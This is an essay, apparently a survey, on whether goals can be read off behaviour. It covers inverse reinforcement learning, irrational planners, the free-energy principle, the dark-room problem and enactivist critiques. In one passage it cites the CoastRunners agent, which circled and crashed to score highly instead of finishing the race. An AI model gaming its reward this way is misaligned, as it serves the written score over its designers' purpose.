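Most behaviour is a series of choices, each of which affects what is possible later. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer a reward from such behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove an analogue of the inversion formula for it. They assume that we know how the environment responds to each action, how heavily the agent discounts the future, and how strongly it favours variety in its actions (which plays the role of 1/β, with a uniform default). They also assume that we know the agent's policy perfectly and that it gives every action some probability. Even then, we can assign any long-run value to each state, and exactly one reward will produce both those values and the policy.

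So there is always a fitting reward, and there are infinitely many others. Imagine a mouse in a box with two rooms, which at every step tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or go through the door. It discounts the future by a tenth per step. The obvious reading is that it is indifferent between the rooms. But the following rewards fit equally well:

- staying in the left room: 0
- going from left to right: −9
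- staying in the right room: 1
- going from right to left: 10

On this reading, being in the right room is worth 10 more than being in the left. The mouse loses 9 by entering it, which cancels the advantage exactly, because 10 one step later is worth 9 now. By leaving, it gains 10 immediately, which offsets everything it gives up by going. Staying and moving are therefore equally good in either room, and the mouse chooses between them with equal probability.

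The two readings predict different behaviour once the box changes. If the experimenter reroutes the door of the left room so that it leads back into the same room, an indifferent mouse will keep tossing its coin there. A mouse with the other rewards would now lose 9 in reward for no gain each time it used that door, so it would almost never do so. Cao and colleagues prove that we can recover an agent's reward up to a constant if we see it act with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates. They emphasise that we often want to know the reward in order to predict what the agent will do when its environment changes. A description that only reproduces behaviour in the present environment may fail at this.

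More data from the same environment will not resolve this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward remains undetermined up to potential shaping, the type of change illustrated by the toll on the right room. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) obtains a unique reward by adding a rule that selects one compatible reward, a kind of least-squares solution. The paper states that this reward is a standard representative and that the ambiguity remains. This convention is useful for comparing results, but it gives no reason to think that it selects the mouse's own reward, if the mouse has one.

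A system's mistakes help us infer its reward. If an agent always takes its best action, we learn which action that is but not by how much it beats the others. We can also learn the margins from how often a noisy agent takes each action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point and shows that the conditions for recovering a reward stay the same when we replace entropy with other penalties from a wide class. But the reward we recover from the same choices depends on the penalty we assume.

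### Some goal for every system

All these results assume that the observer knows what the system believes about its surroundings. McGregor and colleagues, whose theorem about imagined environments formalised Dennett's lectern example, also drop that assumption and ascribe a belief and a goal together. A mouse that walks away from the smell of cheese might want to avoid cheese, or it might want cheese and believe that the cheese is in the other direction.

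Every system has some such reading, but it may be trivial. If we imagine an environment where success is impossible, everything the system does there is optimal.

A stricter test is whether a reading can make one behaviour the only optimal one. Every deterministic behaviour passes this test in the environment where any deviation leads to failure. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that no environment makes a behaviour that involves chance the only optimal one. Suppose a mouse goes left 80 per cent of the time. Its probability of success is 0.8 times the chance of success on the left plus 0.2 times the chance on the right. This average can't be higher than the better of the two chances, so a mouse that always took the better side would do at least as well, and the random mouse is never the only optimal one.

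Adding an information cost reverses the result for the random mouse. Under Ortega and Braun's rule, the 80 per cent mouse is uniquely optimal, because the information cost of becoming more reliable would outweigh the gain. Other kinds of limits can also make random behaviour uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues use an example based on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. In a simple version, a driver passes two identical exits and needs the second, but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives her a one in four chance of getting home, and every other strategy available to her without a memory does worse.

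Requiring the ascribed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence arrives does not exclude any of the sillier readings of a system without memory limits. McGregor and colleagues prove that if such a system is optimal for some imagined environment now, then after any exchange of signals it will be optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that success hasn't happened yet. (If it has, the system's choices can't improve the outcome, so only the other possibility affects which choices are optimal.) An absurd belief that fits at the start can therefore keep fitting for ever. The guarantee can fail for systems with limited memory, which may be one reason McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality will help to distinguish better readings from worse ones.

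In the 1940s, statisticians proved related results called complete class theorems, which concern rules for making decisions from evidence when the true state of the world is unknown. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Under various assumptions, the theorems show that every undominated rule is optimal given some set of prior beliefs.

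The mouse that smells cheese illustrates what such a theorem allows and rules out. In this example, the smell indicates the correct side nine times in ten, and each wrong choice counts as a loss of 1.

- If the mouse follows the smell, it loses 0.1 on average wherever the cheese is. This is optimal if its prior probability for "left" is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.
- If it always goes left, it loses nothing when the cheese is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. This is optimal if it was already at least 90 per cent sure of "left".
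- If it always goes against the smell, it loses 0.9 on average wherever the cheese is. No prior makes this optimal, because following the smell is better in both cases.

No belief can justify the mouse going against the smell, but only because we fixed the loss beforehand. If we instead count finding the cheese as the loss, the same behaviour becomes a competent way to avoid cheese.

### When the way of choosing is open too

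Bounded rationality assumes that a system tends to do what serves its utility, apart from limits that β summarises. People often fall short in more systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether we could infer both a person's goals and her way of pursuing them from behaviour alone. They represent her way of pursuing goals as a planner, a function that maps any reward to a policy. A planner and a reward together explain her behaviour if the planner, given that reward, returns her actual policy.

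Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns this policy whatever the reward. Suppose Ann loses most of her games of chess. We would naturally say that she wants to win but plays badly. There are at least three other explanations that predict every one of her moves just as well:

- She wants nothing, and moves out of fixed habit.
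- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to lose, but always does what a weak player who wanted the opposite would do.

Unlike in the case of the mouse with two rooms, watching Ann in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know what she would do in every state. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn what people want and help them get it. Drawing on an earlier result, they show that whatever the machine does, there is some reward it can't exclude under which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

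Choosing the simplest explanation of Ann's play does not settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Every explanation must contain enough information to generate her moves, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves. Saying that she moves out of habit, or that she wants to make exactly these moves, adds almost nothing to that program, so both are among the simplest explanations. The explanation that she wants to lose is about as simple as the natural one, because we can obtain it from the natural one by adding two minus signs.

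These conclusions hold for any reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as inserting a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account of human biases has to include a great deal of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify how strongly, for which goods, and for whom. They add that people of different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as irrational. The conjecture seems plausible to me, but the shortest program for a person's behaviour may already work by representing goals and planning for them. The natural explanation would then need little extra code, so simplicity would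 no longer count against it, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it over its negation.

Each of the odd explanations of Ann's play has a counterpart in the bounded-rational choice rule. If we set the default policy equal to the observed one, a utility of zero everywhere fits perfectly, and the mouse moves out of habit. If we use the inversion formula, the mouse wants whatever it does. And since the rule contains only the product of β and U, reversing the sign of both changes no prediction. The 80 per cent mouse can then be an anti-rational mouse that hates cheese, with a utility of −1 for cheese and a β of −0.69. The conventions that β is positive and that the default is something like a coin toss exclude these readings, but neither convention comes from data on the mouse.

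Armstrong and Mindermann call such conventions normative assumptions. They observe that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree. They take this to show that people share such assumptions without having learned them by observation. Their theorem covers only evidence from behaviour. If we examined Ann's brain, or a chess program's code, and found something that compares positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, we would have another kind of evidence. We would still need some view about what makes a part of a mechanism count as representing a goal.

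### Three places a utility can come from

It matters, then, how the observer got the utility. She may have taken it from a designer's specification, proposed it before looking at the behaviour, or fitted it to the behaviour afterwards, and all three could give the same list of numbers.

A designer's specification doesn't depend on what the system later does, so the system's behaviour can conflict with it. But the specification may also differ from what the designer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. "Get a high score" would have predicted its behaviour well, unlike "finish the race". Anyone who treats the specification as the system's goal therefore has to say whether they mean the written reward or the purpose behind it,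 and then check that goal against what the system does.

If a system has no designer, as with a mouse, the observer can propose a utility from what she knows about mice in general. One such proposal was that the mouse values crumbs in proportion to their number, and it failed. She can also choose a small family of utilities before seeing the data and then select the one that fits best, as long as some possible behavior would fit none of them.

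A utility fitted afterwards, with no such restriction, only redescribes what happened. With a uniform default and β = 1, the inversion formula makes each option's utility the logarithm of its probability (its negative surprisal) plus a constant. The surprisals of the three doors are 1.61, 1.61 and 0.51 nats, and the differences between them give the fitted utilities of 0, 0 and 1.10. A user of the free-energy principle would reach the same result by calling the mouse's typical door its preferred door.

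The default policy makes some difference because the formula assigns a system a preference only where the system departs from its default. A mouse shut in a box without cheese ends up with no cheese whatever it does. If we apply the formula to outcomes instead of doors, the actual and default probabilities are equal, so the formula assigns the mouse no preference for going without. Similarly, someone with chronic pain would not count as preferring pain if she would have felt it just as often by default. The formula therefore avoids treating these typical outcomes as preferred, but only if the observer can tell what the default would have been, and the observer may have no independent way to find out.

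If the utility is left open, bounded rationality covers every policy that has the same support as the default policy, and McGregor and colleagues' framework covers every system with inputs and outputs. Anyone who considers the free-energy principle trivial because it can ascribe a preference to anything would have to say the same of both frameworks.

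## Whether a system can fail at the goal ascribed to it

If a traveller sets out for Rome and ends up in Naples, we conclude that she failed to reach her goal, not that she wanted to go to Naples. If a goal ascription doesn't allow for this kind of failure, we can't use it to identify what the system was trying to do when things went badly. The two frameworks can differ on whether a system has failed, even in a very simple case. The comparison below is my own.

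### A thermostat without a heater

Someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but the wire to its heater has come loose. The room stays within half a degree of 12 degrees, and the thermostat keeps signaling "on" for weeks.

An observer who treats typical states as preferred would infer the thermostat's preference from the temperature record. If the record follows a bell curve centred on 12 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 20 degrees has 128 nats more surprisal than 12, and the observer would conclude that the thermostat prefers 12 and is succeeding. Reconnecting the wire would reverse this ascribed preference without changing anything inside the thermostat. The loose wire doesn't stop the free-energy principle from applying, because the conditions for a Markov blanket only limit which influences may exist and don't require every permitted influence to be present.

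Suppose another observer states a utility equal to minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20. Its maximum is 0, and at 12 degrees it is −8, so the thermostat is failing by this measure.

The first observer could avoid the disagreement by looking further back. If the heater worked for the previous ten years, the typical temperature is 20 and the cold weeks are an anomaly. But if the electrician never connected the heater, the whole record stays at 12. The stated utility still implies failure, because it came from the dial and the manual.

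However, the thermostat's behaviour supports neither verdict. Its signals change nothing in this room, so "on" and "off" lead to the same temperature and the same utility. Equal utilities cancel in Ortega and Braun's choice rule, which then predicts the default policy whatever β is. It would make the same prediction if the utility peaked at 12 or at 5. Nothing the thermostat does here can favour one temperature goal over another. (MacDermott and colleagues make causal influence a condition of their measure of goal-directedness.)

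To infer from the constant "on" signal that the thermostat wants more heat, we must also assume that it "believes" the signal produces heat. If it "believes" that the signal runs a cooler, the same behaviour suggests that it wants the room colder.

To find the thermostat's goal, we have to ask what it would do if the heater worked. Imagine three thermostats in the cold room, one set to 20 degrees, one set to 25 and one with its switch stuck on. All three signal "on" continuously. If we connect each to a working heater, the first stops signalling at about 20 degrees and the second at about 25, while the third never stops.

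We also have to say what counts as a proper connection. If we wired the first thermostat to a cooler, it would drive the room further from 20 degrees. Its switching point would be the same, but 20 degrees would be a poor description of its goal. So an observer who says that it is failing to reach 20 has already chosen both a temperature and the conditions under which the thermostat is supposed to be able to reach it.

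### The free-energy reply

A defender of the free-energy principle can agree that the thermostat is failing, because an active-inference model separates what a system believes from what it prefers. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the example of an agent that senses warmth from a nearby heat source. The agent forms an accurate belief about the source's temperature by minimising variational free energy, and it chooses actions that lead to preferred outcomes by minimising a different quantity, expected free energy. A thermostat modelled this way can believe that the room is at 12 degrees and still have a preference prior centred on 20.

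Let that prior be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 12 then has 32 nats more surprisal than a reading of 20. Suppose a working heater, in the thermostat's model, would bring the room to 14 within the hour. Signalling "on" should reduce the excess to 18 nats, while signalling "off" would leave it at 32. If the thermostat signals "on" but the room stays at 12, the excess remains 32 nats, which measures how far the thermostat has fallen short of its goal.

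*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* supports this reply by showing that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences. If it has none, free energy is lowest when the agent's beliefs accurately fit its surroundings, so a thermostat would have nothing left to do once it believed that the room was at 12 degrees. Reaching the minimum also requires outcomes that the agent prefers if it does have preferences.

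If the model can learn, it may learn that the signal does nothing. Both signals would then have the same expected surprisal, 32 nats, and neither would be preferable, just as under the choice rule. Negative surprisal under a preference prior works like a utility here, and the thermostat now fails at the same goal under both frameworks.

A thermostat could persist in a cold room for thirty years, so its persistence can't be the source of its preference for 20 degrees. This means giving up what the free-energy principle seemed to offer, a way to infer a system's preferences from its persistence alone. The prior that encodes the preference has to come from somewhere else, such as the designer's specification or a hypothesis stated in advance, just as a utility does. I think this is worth accepting, because a prior fixed in this way can turn out to be wrong. But the general theory then gives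 no more support to a preference for 20 degrees than to a preference for 12.

### The dark room

A well-known puzzle about the free-energy principle raises the same issue. If living things act to keep surprisal low, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection, arguing that the dark room's limited appeal shows that perception and action involve more than reducing surprise.

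Defenders reply that an outcome is surprising only relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes between how surprising a set of states is over the long term, in itself, and how surprising it is given a particular model. The dark room minimises the first but not necessarily the second.

Suppose a mouse can stay in a dark room or go out to a field. In the room it sees only darkness, so its sensations have an entropy of zero. In the field it sees grass, water and other mice equally often, which gives an entropy of 1.10 nats. If the mouse sought only predictable sensations, it would choose the room. But suppose it instead minimizes average surprisal under a model that gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of the other three sights 0.33. The average surprisal is 4.61 nats in the room and 1.11 in the field, so the mouse should leave the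 room.

An organism's model may also cover sensations from inside the body. *The Problems with Prediction* explains that a creature that predicts adequate food and water will find hunger and thirst surprising, however little it can see or hear. Expectations also differ between species. According to the paper on joint agent-environment systems, a human phenotype does not expect a long stay in a dark room, "although a bat might". *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* concludes that we have to assess what an organism minimises case by case, because models vary between species and individuals.

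This reply does the same thing as giving the thermostat a prior centred on 20. If someone shuts a mouse in a dark room for most of its life, darkness is its typical sensation. We can still say it prefers the field, but only because we took its prior from something other than its own record. The paper on exploration and novelty suggests two sources, natural selection and learning. An aversion to dehydration, for example, could be innate because animals without it tended to die before reproducing.

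Natural selection is a much better source of the goal than the individual's record, because an animal can fall short of what kept its ancestors alive. The defender can also appeal to persistence again, at the level of the ancestors, since they did persist. But what was usual for an animal's ancestors may not be good for the animal. The neuroscientists Gershman and Daw, quoted in *The Problems with Prediction*, ask whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in, whether a wolf that finds an unusual abundance of deer should eat only its customary amount, and whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket. In each case the unfamiliar outcome seems better.

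Defenders can answer that expectations form a hierarchy. Sudden wealth would be surprising to the lottery winner given her history, but a deeper expectation of having enough to eat leads her to accept the ticket. This is a reasonable account of what she does, but if she had refused, we could have cited her expectation of remaining poor. Thornton made a related complaint in the original conversation, that if we may ascribe any model to an agent, the dark-room problem disappears but the hypothesis seems to become true by definition.

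The remedy is for the modeller to rank the expectations before observing the choice. Suppose a mouse has always received three crumbs a day and one morning finds thirty. A modeller who gives most weight to the expectation of three crumbs predicts that the mouse will eat three and leave the rest. One who gives most weight to an expectation of being well fed predicts that it will eat more or carry some away. If both commit to their predictions before the mouse arrives, at least one will be wrong.

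Another part of the dark-room problem is that animals play and explore even when they are safe and well fed. *The Problems with Prediction* describes a reply based on uncertainty, in which an agent that can't tell which of several outcomes best matches its priors should try a number of them. This gives a mouse a reason to explore an unfamiliar field, but it doesn't explain where the priors came from, so it doesn't solve the problem of the amphibian.

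### Staying the same and staying alive

Some critics take the enactive approach, which understands the mind through a living body's activity in its world. They think living things have a more immediate source of goals than their ancestry. An organism must keep rebuilding itself or die, and in their view its most basic goal comes from this need.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that the free-energy principle confuses this kind of self-maintenance with mere persistence. They call a network of processes autopoietic if it continually regenerates itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. A crystal forming in a supersaturated solution organises itself and lasts a long time, but it isn't autopoietic, because it reaches a steady state and stays there without having to regenerate the processes that produced it. A cell has to keep regenerating its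 processes, and it is precarious because each of them would tend to run down without the others.

They argue that a steady state doesn't capture this, because a system that has reached one needs no regeneration. They add a second condition, adaptivity, which is the capacity to turn away from courses that lead towards a loss of viability. An adaptive act changes the system's tendencies, for example by altering how its body interacts with its surroundings, so the old steady state may no longer describe the system. An infant who learns to walk after months of crawling hasn't returned to a typical state.

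In *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), the philosopher Kathryn Nave compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity network. The centre monitors millions of sensors to keep the voltage at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand, adjusts prices and calls up reserves, such as water stored near the summit of a Welsh mountain. It even depends to some extent on its own success, because in a long blackout its backup generators would run out of fuel and it would stop working.

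The control centre's copper wires and silicon transistors would survive the blackout, so the centre could carry on as before when the power returned. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and the metabolism that repairs and replaces them also depends on them. Without energy the bacterium falls apart, and restoring the supply later won't put it back together. The disconnected thermostat is like the control centre in this respect, since someone can reconnect its heater after thirty years and expect it to work.

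Nave concludes that stability amid perturbation can't explain why only some things have goals of their own, since pendulums have this stability as well as people. The free-energy theorist must then either treat all such goals as convenient descriptions or find them everywhere. She also thinks the usual enactivist account, which appeals to mutually dependent processes, is too weak, because the planet's water cycle has such processes too. She therefore requires that a system's activity also rebuild the structures that make that activity possible. Her later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), criticizes at length the idea that surviving means continuing to show the same "most likely" pattern of activity.

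Death is awkward for a reading based on persistence. A living mouse in the thermostat's room keeps its body at about 37 degrees. When it dies, its body cools to 12 degrees and may stay there for longer than the mouse lived. If we inferred the mouse's preference from the whole temperature record, we might conclude that it preferred 12 degrees.

Temperatures recorded after a mouse dies aren't the mouse's, because the mouse no longer exists, so its typical states are by definition those it occupies while alive. If we infer its goals from its typical states, we can count a brief chill as a lapse, since a body temperature of 34°C is improbable for a living mouse. But we can't count death as its final failure, because death only ends the period over which we ascribe preferences to it. Enactivists, by contrast, hold that the mouse was working to avoid death.

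Defenders have several answers to the broader objection. Kiverstein, whose views Di Paolo and his co-authors discuss, holds that free-energy minimisation explains how living systems might sustain themselves under precarious conditions. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* goes further and identifies the goal with the process of self-maintenance. An organism's needs keep returning, and in that sense it continually reaches and misses its goal at the same time. This fits hunger well, which a meal satisfies only for a while. But if every living moment is both a success and a failure, the goal doesn't help us distinguish a mouse that is feeding well from one that is starving.

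Other answers concern change over a lifetime. Andy Clark suggests treating an organism's whole life cycle as its strategy for minimising free energy, which might cover an insect's change from larva to adult. Di Paolo and colleagues object that this would make all our activities statistically routine, whereas learning to drive is something new. Wiese and Friston treat the steady state as an idealisation that holds over a relevant period. The critics reply that the principle would then no longer be universal, and that we would need another theory to determine when the idealisation applies. They don't claim to have proved that no future version could succeed.

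The path-based version of the free-energy principle doesn't require a steady state, which meets part of their complaint, but it doesn't solve the problem of death. A mouse with no food will most likely starve, so if its most likely path is the "preferred trajectory", the mouse prefers to starve. To avoid this conclusion, a modeller has to give the mouse a preference prior for being fed, and justify that prior by something other than its most likely path.

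Precariousness could provide the justification, because it gives the modeller a reason, independent of how often a mouse is hungry, to say that starvation is bad for it. But it can't be the only source of goals that a system may fail to achieve. A salmon that dies after swimming upriver to spawn has achieved a goal other than staying alive, and a thermostat can fail to bring a room to 20 degrees even though its existence is never at risk. Precariousness may help to explain why a failure could matter to the mouse, whereas the thermostat's failure matters only to the people in the cold room.

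## The argument that a principle covering everything says nothing about goals

Nave's complaint that pendulums are as stable as people is part of a wider objection. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) give a recent version in *A Matter of Time*, where they write that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions. An observer who ascribes agency wherever she can identify a preferred state can no longer distinguish the norms a system generates for itself from the functions a user imposes on it.

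Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every system that persists meets the conditions of the free-energy principle.
2. We can describe whatever meets those conditions as minimising free energy, and so as seeking preferred states.
3. A system that we can describe in this way is goal-directed.
4. A label that fits everything that persists does not sort persisting things into kinds.

Therefore, when someone uses the principle to conclude that a system is goal-directed, we learn nothing about the system except that it persists.

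A defender has to reject one of the premises or accept the conclusion and explain why it does no harm. Proponents of the principle have done both, sometimes in the same paper. (A similar argument applies to bounded rationality when the utility is left open, since some utility then fits almost any policy.)

### Whether every persisting system qualifies

Ramstead and colleagues come close to asserting that the free-energy principle covers everything that persists. They include human beings, the patterns that form in some chemical mixtures, and even stones over a suitable period. They exclude things with no structure or no environment. Several critics reply that the mathematics applies to far fewer systems.

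Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the literature defines a Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent. One definition concerns influence and restricts which flows may depend on which states. Another concerns probability and requires that, once we know the present state of the boundary, the present state of the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. They construct systems that satisfy each definition but not the other.

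For example, suppose a tin of soup and a stone rest against opposite sides of a metal sheet whose temperature wanders at random. Both drift towards the sheet's temperature, and neither affects the other or the sheet. The rules about influence hold, with the soup as the inside, the stone as the outside and the sheet as the boundary. But if the sheet is at 20 degrees now and the soup is at 25, the sheet was probably warmer a short while ago, so the stone is probably warm too. So knowing the sheet's present temperature doesn't make the soup and the stone independent. If all three respond at the same rate and receive random disturbances of the same strength, the soup and the stone still have a correlation of 0.2 given the sheet's temperature.

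Derivations that start from a steady-state density also have to limit circulation, the part of the flow that runs along lines of equal surprisal. Circulation typically arises when two variables influence each other unequally, as when light changes the state of a retina but the retina doesn't change the light. Some versions of the principle forbid circulation between the boundary and the states on either side of it. Biehl and colleagues prove that this restriction, combined with the rules about influence, prevents sensory states from directly affecting internal ones and active states from directly affecting external ones. The four groups then form a chain, in which external states interact with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal. In Friston's example of a single cell, the surface membrane could affect the interior only through the filaments beneath it, so it is doubtful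 whether "sensory" is still the right word for the membrane.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, reached a similar result by a different method. They calculated the statistics of the simplest systems that could show the required behaviour, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. Both the Markov blanket, in its probabilistic sense, and the limit on circulation held only for a narrow range of couplings. To remove circulation across the boundary, they had to make all the interactions between the groups symmetric. Living things don't usually interact with their surroundings so symmetrically. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger or more complicated couplings to make these conditions even harder to meet, but leave that for others to test.

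They also question how much the steady-state version tells us about systems that do qualify. It describes the average flow of a variable for a given state of the boundary, and this average can be a bad guide to what the system does. Take an outside variable y and a boundary variable b, with

dy = (−y + 2b) dt + noise,

db = (−b − y) dt + noise,

where the two noises are independent and equally strong. Without noise, the pair spirals in to zero. Now suppose b is 1. The average value of y is then 0.2, and its average flow is 1.8, which points away from zero. But b is falling at an average rate of 1.2, and the most likely value of y falls with it, at a rate of 0.24. An observer who relied on the average flow would think that y was leaving the state towards which it is in fact settling. Aguilera and colleagues compare such averages to the claim that a population's actions maximise its fitness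 on average, which may be true without telling us much about what any one animal will do.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledge that earlier papers left room for confusion about how a system's most likely state moves, and they say the critique has improved the theory. They also argue that the critique misinterprets surprisal and variational free energy, especially their slopes and minima.

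The path-based version avoids much of this dispute because it assumes no steady state. If we know where the soup and the stone started and the whole history of the sheet's temperature, observing the soup gives us no further information about the stone. This independence follows from the rules about influence and from separate random knocks, so it doesn't require a ban on circulation. The remaining conditions still exclude some systems, and Friston and colleagues interpret only certain kinds of system in terms of inference.

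Another objection is that free-energy theorists treat the Markov blanket, a modelling device, as if it were a physical boundary. Jelle Bruineberg and his co-authors argue this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. The term comes from work on networks of variables, in which a variable's blanket consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. In a doctor's model, the blanket of a lung infection might consist of a weak immune system, a cough, and a dusty workplace that also causes coughing. These do not surround the infection, and if the doctor adds a variable to her model, the blanket may change even though the patient has not.

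Ramstead and colleagues answer a closely related charge, that the principle confuses the map with the territory. They say that it involves two levels of modelling, in which a scientist models a system as something that itself models its surroundings. This is coherent, but the scientist still chooses the variables. If her choice partly determines whether a thing has a boundary, more things will have one, and the claim that every persisting system qualifies becomes easier to defend. However, the principle would then apply so widely partly because she is free to redescribe things.

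The objections that the principle covers too little and that it covers everything can't both be right about the same version. If the conditions for the steady-state version are as rare as Aguilera and colleagues found, that version doesn't apply to everything that persists, and the triviality argument fails at its first step. But this doesn't help defenders much, because that version may then fail to apply to cells and brains too.

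### From a description to a goal

The claim that every qualifying system minimises free energy rests on the free-energy lemma, which assigns beliefs to a system's internal states. Biehl and colleagues examined an early form of the lemma and found that it is false for some systems with a Markov blanket if the beliefs can depend only on the internal states. If the beliefs can also depend on the state of the blanket, the lemma is "trivially true", because we can define the belief as the correct probability distribution.

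The bacterium with one receptor shows why the trivial version is useless. Suppose its internal chemical is always high, whatever the receptor does. An observer who is allowed to consult the receptor can still ascribe a perfect belief about food to the bacterium, but the chemical contributes nothing to that ascription. The observer could ascribe the same belief to a grain of sand inside the bacterium. The one-to-one condition in the path-integral paper excludes this case. The mathematical claim then seems sound, but it no longer covers every system with a boundary.

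Even if we accept the mathematics, we need a further reason to conclude that these systems have goals. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s is a good test. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) modelled the governor as an active-inference agent, in a paper whose title places the governor's predictions "in the eye of the beholder".

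We can translate a simplified governor in a similar way. Suppose its valve closes by 0.1 per cent of its range each second for every revolution per minute above 60, and opens at the same rate for every revolution per minute below 60. We give the governor a bell-curve preference prior over speeds, centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 2. At 64 revolutions per minute, surprisal is 2 nats above its minimum, and its slope is 1 nat per revolution per minute. If the valve closes by 0.4 per cent a second for each unit of that slope, the governor behaves exactly as the original rule describes. We can then say that it predicts a speed of 60 and acts to make the prediction come true.

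A standard deviation of 4 would work equally well. The slope at 64 would fall to a quarter of a nat per revolution, but the valve would move at the same speed if it closed by 1.6 per cent a second per unit of slope. We therefore can't tell from the valve's movement whether the governor has a strong preference and a slow response or a weak preference and a fast one. Bounded rationality has the same problem with utility and β.

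The centre of the prior, by contrast, has consequences we can check. If an engineer connects another machine to the engine and the speed drops to 56, a governor that seeks 60 opens the valve, while one that seeks 50 closes it. So the claim that the governor seeks 60 revolutions could turn out to be false, and anyone who doesn't know how the linkage works could use it to make predictions. An engineer who already knows the original rule gains no new predictions from it. The translation also gives her no evidence that any part of the governor represents a speed of 60, because the modeller wrote that number into the prior.

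If a system has a goal whenever ascribing one predicts its behaviour well, then the governor has a goal, but the evidence comes from loading the engine and watching the valve. If having a goal requires something inside the system that represents the goal and causes the behaviour, then rewriting the governor's equation can't show whether the governor has one. The existence of a free-energy description doesn't imply that a system is goal-directed in either sense.

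Many proponents would agree. Ramstead and colleagues use "as if" wording, and they say that the principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and makes no claim about what things really are. If the principle only describes systems, the triviality argument fails at its third step, because describing a system does not amount to claiming that it has a goal.

But Ramstead and colleagues go further in the same paper, claiming that we can understand anything that could be modelled as performing inference as really performing an elementary kind of inference. They add that we can't meaningfully distinguish a system that infers from one that only looks as if it does, unless we break the blanket and look inside. A reader who accepts both points will find it hard to keep saying that the beliefs and preferences are only apparent. The appeal to what is hidden is weak in the case of the governor,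 because we can watch every part of it move and still have to decide whether the height of the balls counts as a belief about the speed of the engine.

Another difficulty is that the lemma concerns what a system "believes" about its surroundings over the same period as its own path, whereas what we ordinarily call a goal concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Roman Leventov makes this point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, an essay that defends the principle against the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He isn't convinced by the single sentence in which the path-integral paper moves from beliefs about the present to a "direction of travel" into the future. He tentatively concludes that the principle is not in itself a theory of agency. Active inference is one, because it adds beliefs about the future, though he regards it as inspired by the principle rather than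 derived from it. On this view, active inference assumes a system's preferences, and the principle doesn't need to explain where they come from.

### What a universal principle can still do

A defender can also accept that the principle covers everything and deny that this makes it useless. Every object around us has a mass, so we can't sort objects by whether they have one. But masses differ, and we learn a lot by weighing things. Similarly, we may learn something from finding out which free energy a system minimises, even if we learn nothing from the fact that it minimises one.

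The comparison with Hamilton's principle, which Friston and colleagues make in their simpler account, supports this reply. To apply Hamilton's principle, a physicist writes down a function that is, in simple cases, kinetic energy minus potential energy. The potential energy of a ball thrown upwards is proportional to its height, while that of a weight on a spring is proportional to the square of its distance from the resting position. Hamilton's principle holds for both, but the two functions lead to different predictions. A ball thrown at 1 metre per second returns to the hand after 0.2 seconds, and a ball thrown twice as fast takes twice as long. A one-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre returns to its resting position after 0.31 seconds, however hard we push it. A physicist who wrote down the wrong function would soon discover her mistake and change the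 function, but she would keep the principle.

A physicist can weigh the ball before anyone throws it, but an observer who calculates surprisal from a record of a system's states, and then says that the system tends to be in states of low surprisal, has only repeated the record. She can also use the record to predict drift, as with the marble in syrup, and that prediction could fail. If someone drained the syrup, for example, the marble would swing past the bottom of the bowl. But the prediction is about motion, and she could make it equally well without calling the bottom of the bowl "preferred".

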